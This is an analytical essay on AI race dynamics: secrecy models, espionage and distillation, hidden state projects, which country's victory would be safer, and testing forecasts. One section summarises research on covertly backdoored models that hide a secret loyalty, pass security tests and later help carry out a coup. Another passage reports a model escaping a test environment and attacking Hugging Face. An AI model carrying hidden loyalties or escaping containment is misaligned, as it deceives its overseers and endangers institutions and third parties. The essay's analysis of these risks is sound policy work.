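Bostrom mostly considers what would happen if developers shared their code and methods. They would then differ mainly in compute and data, so the race would be closer. A leader that took six months to make its system safe might then lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Closed development allows bigger leads, because one group can have an idea that nobody else has.

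Secrecy also favours large groups. In a deliberately simple example, Bostrom supposes that building AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years then has a probability of 1 − exp(−rny) of finding any given idea, and a probability of (1 − exp(−rny))^k of finding all of them.

Suppose a group has a 39 per cent chance of finding each idea. A group twice as large then has a 63 per cent chance. If building AI takes only one idea, the larger group is 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but if it takes five, the larger group is about 11 times as likely. In an open race, the winner might only have to add the last idea to a shared stock, so a group's chances would rise roughly in proportion to its size.

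Bostrom counts big corporations as well as national projects among his large groups, and he does not say which would be larger. Today the argument favours companies, because they employ most of the leading researchers.

Openness could help governments. If everyone had the same algorithms, compute would matter more, and Bostrom thinks governments can control compute more easily than they can control ideas. He is unsure whether openness would help or hurt established powers overall, because nobody knows whether hardware or software will be the bottleneck.

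He also considers how openness affects nationalisation. Openness about what systems can do makes a government takeover more likely, because officials can see when and where to step in, whereas openness about methods makes it less likely, because developers in many countries then have the technology and there is less to seize. A government that wants to take over should therefore prefer public capabilities and secret methods. The leading American companies work roughly this way today, advertising what most of their models can do but not how they made them.

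Secrecy can protect a company from its own state as well as from foreign ones. If the companies hid their capabilities too, Washington might miss its chance. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger of an AI race depends on what the teams know about each other. In the model, n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

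A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this for three cases, which differ in whose capabilities the teams know. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means that the most capable team's lead could be up to twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

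| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster: two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leader can see how close the second team is and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. It sets its safety level at the capability gap between them divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. However, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when e is low and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is also low.

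According to this argument, secrecy about progress makes a race safer and spying makes it more dangerous, but this is no reason to think that secrecy helps anyone win. In all three cases the most capable team wins, because the others never cut their precautions by enough to overtake it. Since capabilities are random, every team has the same chance of being the most capable.

No team in the model is a state. To represent one, the model would have to give a team some special advantage, such as seeing its rivals' capabilities while hiding its own. A good intelligence service provides this advantage, but none of the three cases includes it. The teams also cannot steal methods from each other, because their capabilities are fixed from the start. So neither this model nor Bostrom's paper supports a forecast that a government would win a closed race.

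### How know-how leaves a closed developer

Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs. Those who spoke to Harris and Harris generally believed that a single insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A government has an advantage because it can restrict where people with secret knowledge travel and work, while Californian companies cannot enforce even ordinary non-compete agreements. But a government would have trouble recovering anything that researchers had passed on before their work became secret.

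Espionage is harder to measure because successful spies go unnoticed. The clearest public case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. Other evidence comes from anonymous sources. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China. A former OpenAI researcher said that two security flaws, which together could have exposed the company's most valuable model weights, went unfixed for months after staff reported them. His account does not show that anyone exploited them.

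Harris and Harris point out that even if a thief copied a model perfectly, the victim could still get better results from it by running it on more chips. A stolen model would therefore be worth less to China, which is short of compute, than to a country with as many chips as the United States.

There is much more public evidence about distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

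Anthropic's later figures are far higher. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company has now accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over nine times February's total for three companies. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

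In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, made similar accusations in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six firms, says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses the technique. China also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

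These figures show how many questions the companies allegedly asked, but not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders cannot easily check its attributions. Even if the accusations are true, a government may know about distillation without directing it.

Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. It doesn't require that model's code or weights, only its outputs. A state project without customers would be almost immune to it, so this is where secrecy would help a government most. But companies can also make distillation harder. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because its defences were stronger, and turned to an older model. Know-how also flows towards the United States. Tom's Hardware cites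 a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among others, to generate early training data for its own.

Most Chinese laboratories choose to publish their models' weights, and Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face. Published weights usually come without the training data, so they don't fully reveal how a model was made. The Chinese government could order companies to stop publishing, but they would lose much of the outside use and adaptation that Luong thinks has helped them keep up. Anyone who forecasts that China would win a closed race is therefore assuming that it would give up an approach that is working fairly well.

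### Two secrets that held and one that leaked

A government might already have a secret project that is ahead of every company. States have hidden important discoveries and very large programmes before.

In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. This was public-key cryptography, which now protects payments and messages on the internet. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997, but its lead lasted only about three years, because academics in the United States published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ made little use of its discovery in that time, partly because the computers of the day were too slow.

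Biopreparat was a much larger secret. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons. It looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, but many of its tens of thousands of employees worked on weapons. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, especially after anthrax from a military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Satellite images showed the buildings but not the work inside them, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

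The Manhattan Project hid more than 100,000 workers from Germany, Japan and most Americans, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed information about the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American design. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, so for years the Americans believed their secret was safer than it was.

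Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue for secrecy. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission, and they eventually agreed. One result they withheld was that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it would not work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Scientists began this secrecy themselves, before there was a large government project. The secrecy also revealed something, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans and British had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

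If AGI depended on one idea that took little computing power to use, a small government team might hide it as GCHQ did, though others might soon find the same idea. A project that needed enormous computing power would be more like Biopreparat, because it would have to hide what its buildings were for. But it would also have to outpace companies that could hire and publish openly. Biopreparat had no such competitors, and its scientists could not easily leave the country.

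### What a hidden AI project would leave behind

A large project would leave several kinds of trace:

- **Chips.** It would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips from a few manufacturers whose sales analysts follow closely.
- **Power.** A site that used a gigawatt would need substations and transmission lines, and its cooling systems would give off heat that satellites can detect.
- **Construction.** Satellites would see the building work, and suppliers would know about their orders. Harris and Harris warn that local records and freedom of information requests could also give a site away.
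- **Missing researchers.** Well-known people would leave their jobs, stop publishing and no longer appear at conferences, which is the sort of clue that Flerov noticed.

A government could disguise many of these traces by putting the project inside a company's existing data centres. Suppose the project needed the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips, about two thirds of what the largest known company site has. On ChinaTalk's estimate, that would be more than a third of China's total, and companies already short of chips would probably notice. It would be a much smaller share of the total in the United States, but the government would need help from the cloud companies that own most of the chips. Those companies would then know about the project, and it would hardly be an example of a state beating them.

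A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the absence of traces should matter. Suppose that before looking, someone gives a 5 per cent chance that a state project is secretly ahead. If the project exists, there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders see no trace of it. If it doesn't exist, that chance is 95 per cent rather than 100, because ordinary data centres sometimes look suspicious. Seeing no trace should then lower the estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

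In 10,000 such cases, the project would exist in 500, and 150 of those would show no trace. It would not exist in the other 9,500, and 9,025 of those would show no trace. Outsiders would therefore see nothing in 9,175 cases, and the project would exist in 150 of them, or about 1.6 per cent. Finding no trace cuts the probability by about two thirds, from 5 per cent. Finding a trace would raise it to about 42 per cent, so the project would still be more likely not to exist.

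The probability that a secret government project exists depends heavily on how well a government could hide it. If a real project had an 80 per cent chance of leaving no visible trace, finding none would lower the probability only from 5 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. For a small team like GCHQ's, the chance of seeing no trace might be 95 per cent whether or not the team existed, so finding none would leave the probability at 5 per cent. Satellite images and chip sales would reveal nothing about such a team unless it began to use its idea on a large scale.

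## What is assumed about the winner's character and motives

Some people would be frightened by a small secret team with AGI if it worked for Beijing but reassured if it worked for Washington. People often go from predicting that a state would win to claiming that one state must win, or that another must not, because of their beliefs about how the winner would behave.

| Assumption | In the case for an American victory | In the case against a Chinese one |
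|---|---|---|
| The state acts as one agent | The United States decides how to use AGI | The Communist Party decides |
| Its present regime predicts its later conduct | Courts, elections and the press still restrain it after it wins | It treats the world as it treats its own citizens |
| Its attitude to dominance is known | It uses its lead to protect others | It uses its lead to conquer or coerce |
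| Its attitude to safety is known | It spends part of its lead on precautions | It skips precautions to catch up |
| Its developer shares its aims | Companies supply what the government needs | Companies do as the Party tells them |

Some arguments for racing don't depend on all of these assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is morally right. The self-interest claim requires only that a government fear domination by its rival, so officials in Beijing can use it as easily as officials in Washington. The moral claim requires evidence that the whole world would be better off if one particular country won.

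### The case for a democratic winner

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case in a July 2024 newspaper article, calling control of AI the "urgent question of our time" (reported in Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, 2024). He predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would make foreign companies hand over user data, and would also find new ways to spy on their own citizens or build "next-generation cyberweapons to use against other countries" (reproduced in OODA Loop, 2024).

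Amodei gives the fullest reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI would remove that limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. An AI agent that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions. AI could also advise the ruler on strategy. If one country's military controlled such systems and other countries had nothing similar, Amodei thinks the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

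He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious danger because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. A balance of power would not fully reassure him, because several autocracies could each use AI to make their own rule permanent without conquering one another.

In a June 2026 policy essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would help defend each other and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

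Amodei's argument about repression at home is stronger than his argument about conquest. The Chinese Communist Party already watches and censors its citizens, so he only has to assume it would keep doing so with better tools. To predict conquest, he has to assume the Party wants to conquer other countries, which its conduct at home does not establish.

### Autocratic or aggressive?

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* attacks Amodei on this point, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and that Americans should ask instead whether China is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI. The essay also faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like preparations for an attack, so its rival arms too and both end up less safe.

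A supporter of Amodei could reply that a government with no foreign ambitions today might acquire some once its neighbours could no longer resist. But this applies to any government, including a democratic one. Mateusz points out that the United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to change a government or help its preferred side win. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other, but they do fight other kinds of state. Canada, as a democracy, therefore has a reason to prefer an American winner, but the Chinese government can take very little reassurance from the winner being a democracy.

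### How a monopoly could undo democratic checks

The case for a democratic winner also assumes the country would still be a democracy after it won. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how this assumption could fail. Coups have always needed supporters, such as soldiers to seize buildings and officials to keep the government running. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

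Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve its users. The model passes its security tests, the army installs it in robots, and it later helps to carry out a coup. Models with secret loyalties might also build them into the next generation.
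- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best systems for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

A national emergency project would make all three easier, because it would put the best systems in one place, let few people inspect them and give everyone a reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman also expect such a project to concentrate power.

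The same thing could happen in China. A leader there depends on the support of senior Party members, generals and the police, and AI could let him rule without it. Describing a Chinese win as a win for the Communist Party could therefore be as inaccurate as describing an American win as a win for democracy.

Amodei accepts much of this. His list of dangers puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies, one of which he runs, fourth. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. In the June essay he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would make autonomous weapons subject to courts and legislation, and ban their use inside the United States. He would stop agencies from buying personal data for mass surveillance, and give people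 facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A democracy is more likely to adopt such measures than a one-party state, because legislators, judges and journalists can demand them. But the measures have to be in place before anyone has a monopoly, since a monopolist could ignore them.

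The risk of a coup can change whether a democracy should race, even for someone who still prefers a democratic winner. As an invented example, suppose the chance of lasting tyranny is 80 per cent if an authoritarian state wins and 20 per cent if a democracy wins, and that racing raises the democracy's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Racing then lowers the risk of tyranny by 12 percentage points, which is 20 per cent of the 60-point difference. If the danger of a coup raises the chance of tyranny after a democratic win from 20 to 50 per cent, racing lowers the risk by only 6 points. If racing also adds an 8-point risk of an equally bad accident with AI, it is worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second.

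### Who would make the decisions?

People who talk about what "China" or "America" wants treat each country as a single decision-maker. This can be misleading, as China's policy on open-weight models shows. Laboratory heads reported no pressure to close their models even as news reports said officials were considering export restrictions. In a conference report by Graylin and colleagues, Graylin gives three possible explanations: the laboratories might not have been told, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restrictions might be narrower than they sound. If officials disagree, China has no single motive on this question.

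Chinese companies and their government also want different things. Central and local authorities are both trying to buy shares in start-ups, according to Graylin, while companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

American developers do not always share their government's aims either, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Futurism reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology companies that they will be nationalised if they take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military. Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but did not think this very likely on the current trajectory. If companies already did what the government wanted, nationalisation would be much less of a threat.

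Liang and other Chinese founders mostly talk about AGI or useful products, while Amodei says that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. Judged by their words alone, the leading American founders seem more interested in military power than the Chinese ones, contrary to the usual picture of the two countries. But their words may reflect commercial interests, since talking about the military could hurt a Chinese company's access to foreign customers and American chips, and could help an American company win defence contracts.

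### What counts as evidence of motive

Evidence about motives is more useful when it is hard to fake. The ranking below goes from strongest to weakest evidence and applies to either country.

| Evidence | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly actions | Someone gives up money, time or power to do them | A frightened state and an ambitious one may do the same thing |
| Internal documents | The writers are not trying to impress outsiders | Leaks are selective, and a memo may never become policy |
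| Binding rules | They restrict real behaviour and show what officials worry about | Officials may enforce them weakly or use them for something else |
| Public speeches | They commit the speaker to a position in front of others | Breaking that commitment may cost very little |
| Nationality or regime type | It gives a starting estimate when little else is known | It gives the same answer whatever a government does |

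The Pentagon Papers show why internal documents are better evidence of motives than speeches. This secret official history of the Vietnam War, which newspapers published in 1971, revealed that American leaders had misled the public about their aims and prospects. But a speech counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when the head of an AI company warns that AI companies are dangerous. Even then, the speaker may benefit, because a warning that a product could overthrow governments also advertises its power to investors.

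A developer's public promises may not match how it allocates its resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the team never got the promised share.

Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that safety is a high priority at a company, and assigns these probabilities:

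| What the company does | If safety is a high priority | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the promise | 80% | 60% |
| Then fails to provide the computing power | 20% | 70% |

The promise raises the estimate only from 50 to 57 per cent, because a company with other priorities might also make it to attract researchers or please regulators. The failure to deliver then lowers the estimate to 28 per cent. If the company had made no promise and had given safety research little computing power, with the same 20 and 70 per cent probabilities, the estimate would be 22 per cent. The budget therefore affects the estimate much more than the promise does, but it is not conclusive, because the company might have paid for safety work in other teams, and the press report might be wrong.

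The same reasoning applies to Chinese promises. Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 dealt at length with AI safety. In Graylin and colleagues' report, Triolo writes that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". A reader who used the same probabilities but didn't know what Beijing spends on preventing dangerous AI could raise their estimate only from 50 to 57 per cent.

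### Would China be less careful?

American executives have often said that China will not let regulation slow it down. Mateusz quotes Eric Schmidt, who said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Two years later China introduced binding rules on generative AI. Companies had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, so Baidu had to wait. The US federal government has no equivalent requirement. Strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 still appeared while the rules were in force, as Loke notes in Graylin and colleagues' report.

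However, Chinese regulators mainly use these rules to control politically sensitive content. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, and that the risk of losing control of AI is largely absent from their priorities. A regulator that can delay a chatbot over political content could also delay one that helps people make weapons, but it would need to test for that ability and want to stop it.

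Triolo sees more change than Graylin. He describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that study and test advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a large testing system called OpenCompass, and a Beijing institute led by Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks. But the Shanghai laboratory also trains its own models, and Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand another developer's model before release. The two accounts are compatible because Graylin is mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo is describing researchers who do not yet have power over those companies and regulators.

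Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu signed a set alongside American companies at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar ones in China that December. These commitments are closer to speeches than to binding rules, as are those American companies made under the September 2026 accord. In his June essay, Amodei says companies can change voluntary frameworks much more easily than governments can change laws. He presents this as an advantage because early rules may target the wrong risks, but it also lets a company weaken a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

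Developers in both countries use arguments about safety or the race to ask for things they want anyway. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners. This is plausible, since testing uses computing power, but a laboratory that simply wanted more chips would say the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed rules on its use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. OpenAI would have reason to argue this even if it only wanted free training data.

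The American record does not support a general claim that democracies are careful. President Trump revoked President Biden's testing order within days of taking office, so the country's safety policy changed under the same form of government. Company conduct also varies. Anthropic acted cautiously at the expense of sales when it withheld Mythos from the public. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. We can infer little about OpenAI's motives from that accident, but it is good evidence that the company's precautions failed.

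Outsiders probably hear about a larger share of American accidents than of Chinese ones. Triolo lists independent organisations beginning to test models in the West, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and says China has yet to build anything comparable. Comparing counts of known accidents would therefore be unfair to American companies. Outsiders' better access to information is also an advantage for the United States, because officials and competitors can correct mistakes they know about.

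### Do the two governments want to dominate?

Official American language is more aggressive than China's. An executive order from January 2025 makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. China has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but in Shanghai Xi emphasised openness and shared benefits. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries.

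None of these statements shows that either government wants world domination. "AI dominance" can mean selling the most chips and models. Mateusz likewise argues that China could want to lead in AI and grow stronger through it without seeking complete control over other countries. He finds that the Party has not clearly said whether it would seek such control.

Actions are more informative but still ambiguous. Washington has given up chip sales to slow China down, which a government might do either to dominate or because it feared being dominated. Beijing has let companies publish their best models, which would be an odd way to seek a monopoly. But the companies say they publish for commercial reasons, and a follower loses less than a leader by giving models away. If Beijing restricted exports of its most advanced models, that would be some evidence that it wants exclusive control, though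 no more than similar American restrictions would be.

Beijing gives up little in many of its diplomatic offers. Graylin reports that Chinese contacts most often asked Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and offered joint investment in poorer countries and less aggressive export competition. He agrees with sceptics that such offers serve Chinese interests, but thinks some agreements would still be worth having if each side could check what the other did.

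A government would reveal most about its motives by doing something that a government planning to dominate would refuse to do, such as letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. Neither government has publicly accepted that. Graylin suggests smaller steps, including tests that both countries recognise and a common way of describing AI accidents. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. They expected to remain adversaries and could sign it without trusting each other's motives.

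## How predictions of a winning state can be tested

Outsiders can check some parts of a forecast, such as who runs a laboratory and by what date, but they can only guess at a government's motives. Few forecasts are precise enough to check. Supporters of the claim "China will win the AI race" could defend it after almost any outcome by pointing to robot factories, cheap models or a single test score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, says that a vague forecast is more likely to come true. He still thinks detailed forecasts are worth making because they offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely.

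### Making a loose claim precise

A prediction that a state will win can be tested if it names the state, the kind of control, the capability, the date and what counts as winning. Here is one way to rewrite "China will win the AI race".

| Part | Precise wording | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| State | The central government of China | A city government or a private Chinese company gets there alone |
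| Control | Officials decide what the project trains and who may use it | The state only owns shares or buys the product |
| Capability | The project's AI does ten years' worth of AI research in one year | The AI speeds up research by less than that |
| Date | By 31 December 2030 | The project gets there in 2031 |
| Winning | No rival matches it for 12 months, and by the end of 2033 the United States stops training frontier models because China demands it | A rival catches up in six months, or the United States refuses |

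Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how government control is defined. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, one market asks *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. Its rules count a government project that becomes the country's leading laboratory, but exclude a relationship like the one between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner says the government project he predicts might have that kind of relationship with the Defense Department. The same contracts could therefore fulfil his forecast and leave the Manifold question unresolved. In another Manifold market, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a trader asked whether Palantir would count as an AI company.

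The capability in the table comes from a forecasting workshop at the think tank IAPS, with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) reports that they called it AIR-10. AIR-10 is narrower than AGI and easier to debate using numbers, though someone still has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. A definition proposed in Congress is harder to apply. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across "a wide variety of domains". It lists several of these domains, but people could still disagree about how many a system has to master.

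Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly rewrites a company's forecast. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions. Using its own definition of powerful AI, Redwood estimates about a 6 per cent chance that it will arrive by early 2027.

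Intermediate predictions are especially useful when the final event might be secret. The creator of a Manifold market on *AI 2027* avoided questions such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research, because nobody could settle them accurately. The Chinese forecast above has the same problem, so it needs earlier signs that outsiders can see. For example, it could add a prediction that, by the end of 2028, Beijing will have put at least two leading developers under one management or sent more than half of China's AI chips to one project. A forecaster who had seen neither by then should lower the estimate without waiting until 2030.

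### Multiplying the steps

A precise forecast also needs a probability, and people often get one by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a forecaster gives these invented values, assuming that someone builds AGI:

- 0.3 that a particular state takes control of a leading project before AGI
- 0.5 that this state is then first
- 0.4 that its lead then lasts a year
- 0.5 that it then gains dominance

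Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. This is correct for this one route if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it can mislead in two ways.

The steps may be correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or gradual, and each step is more likely if progress is explosive.

| Step | Explosive progress | Gradual progress | Average |
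|---|---|---|---|
| State takes control before AGI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| That state is first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lead lasts a year | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| State gains dominance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.134 | 0.002 | 0.068 |

The averages for the four steps are the forecaster's original numbers, but the true probability is 6.8 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives less than half of that, because the steps tend to succeed together. Steps can also be negatively correlated. For example, explosive progress might leave a government too little time to take control. If the two numbers in the top row are swapped, the probability falls to 3.5 per cent.

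The product also covers only one way for a state to win. Other ways require neither control before AGI nor a lead of a full year.

| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes control early, comes first and keeps its lead for a year | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.030 |
| The state takes control early and comes first, but its lead is shorter and still decisive | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
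| The state takes control early and comes second, then steals the leader's model, overtakes it and dominates | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0075 |
| The state has no early control, but seizes the leading company after it reaches AGI, keeps the lead and dominates | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Total | | 0.0745 |

The total is about 7 per cent, more than twice the original answer. The probabilities can be added only because no two of the routes can happen together. The seizure route adds almost as much as the original route, so someone who considers only national laboratories would miss a large part of the risk.

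Even a well-made estimate is hard to test by waiting to see whether a state wins. If one person puts the chance at 3 per cent and another at 7, both will look right if no state does. Their estimates for the separate steps are easier to check against events, especially those for state control, because any such control should be visible years before anyone gains dominance.

### How earlier forecasts have done

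A fair assessment of forecasts has to separate those that are wrong from those that are early or not yet due. A forecast is early if its date has passed but the event is visibly on its way. Without the requirement of visible progress, forecasters could always ask for more time, and no forecast would ever count as wrong.

| Forecast | Date given | Record to December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
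| Aschenbrenner: a US government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merged laboratories or central project | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: open models trail by a couple of years | As AGI gets closer | They trail by months | Wrong so far |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon begins contracting with the leading US company | Late 2026 | Leading companies had government contracts earlier | Right, but it happened sooner |
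| *AI 2027*: Beijing starts nationalising AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Wrong on its date |
| *AI 2027*: China's best researchers have merged into one group | Mid-2027 | Developers remain separate | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: Washington plans to give rivals' data centres to the leader | August 2027 | No known plan | Not yet due |
| Lee: China has an 80–20 lead in AI that sees and hears | 2023 | No agreed measure | Impossible to grade |

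Aschenbrenner gives slightly different dates within one chapter of Situational Awareness. He opens by predicting "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and later says it will be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. On the most generous reading, he predicts the merger, the secure site and the money from Congress by the end of 2028.

Little of this had begun by December 2026. Early that month, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei had called for oversight. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI. His Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, a much smaller role than running a laboratory. In November the attorney general said that development would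 "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market the same month, as Zvi's *AI #195* noted on the day. A government about to merge the laboratories would have had good reason to stop the sale, although the state could still take control of a listed company later.

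Aschenbrenner predicted the debate more accurately than the project itself. He expected people in Washington to be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. If enacted, Harrigan's amendment, offered in June 2026, would have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project under Pentagon leadership, including its size, location and chain of command, but it would not start the project.

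His forecast about open models was less accurate. In a footnote, he expected them to keep spreading the benefits of AI but to stay a couple of years behind the frontier. The Singapore Consensus estimates the gap at 3 to 12 months. This matters for his wider argument because securing the best laboratories delays rivals less if anyone can download a similar model within a year.

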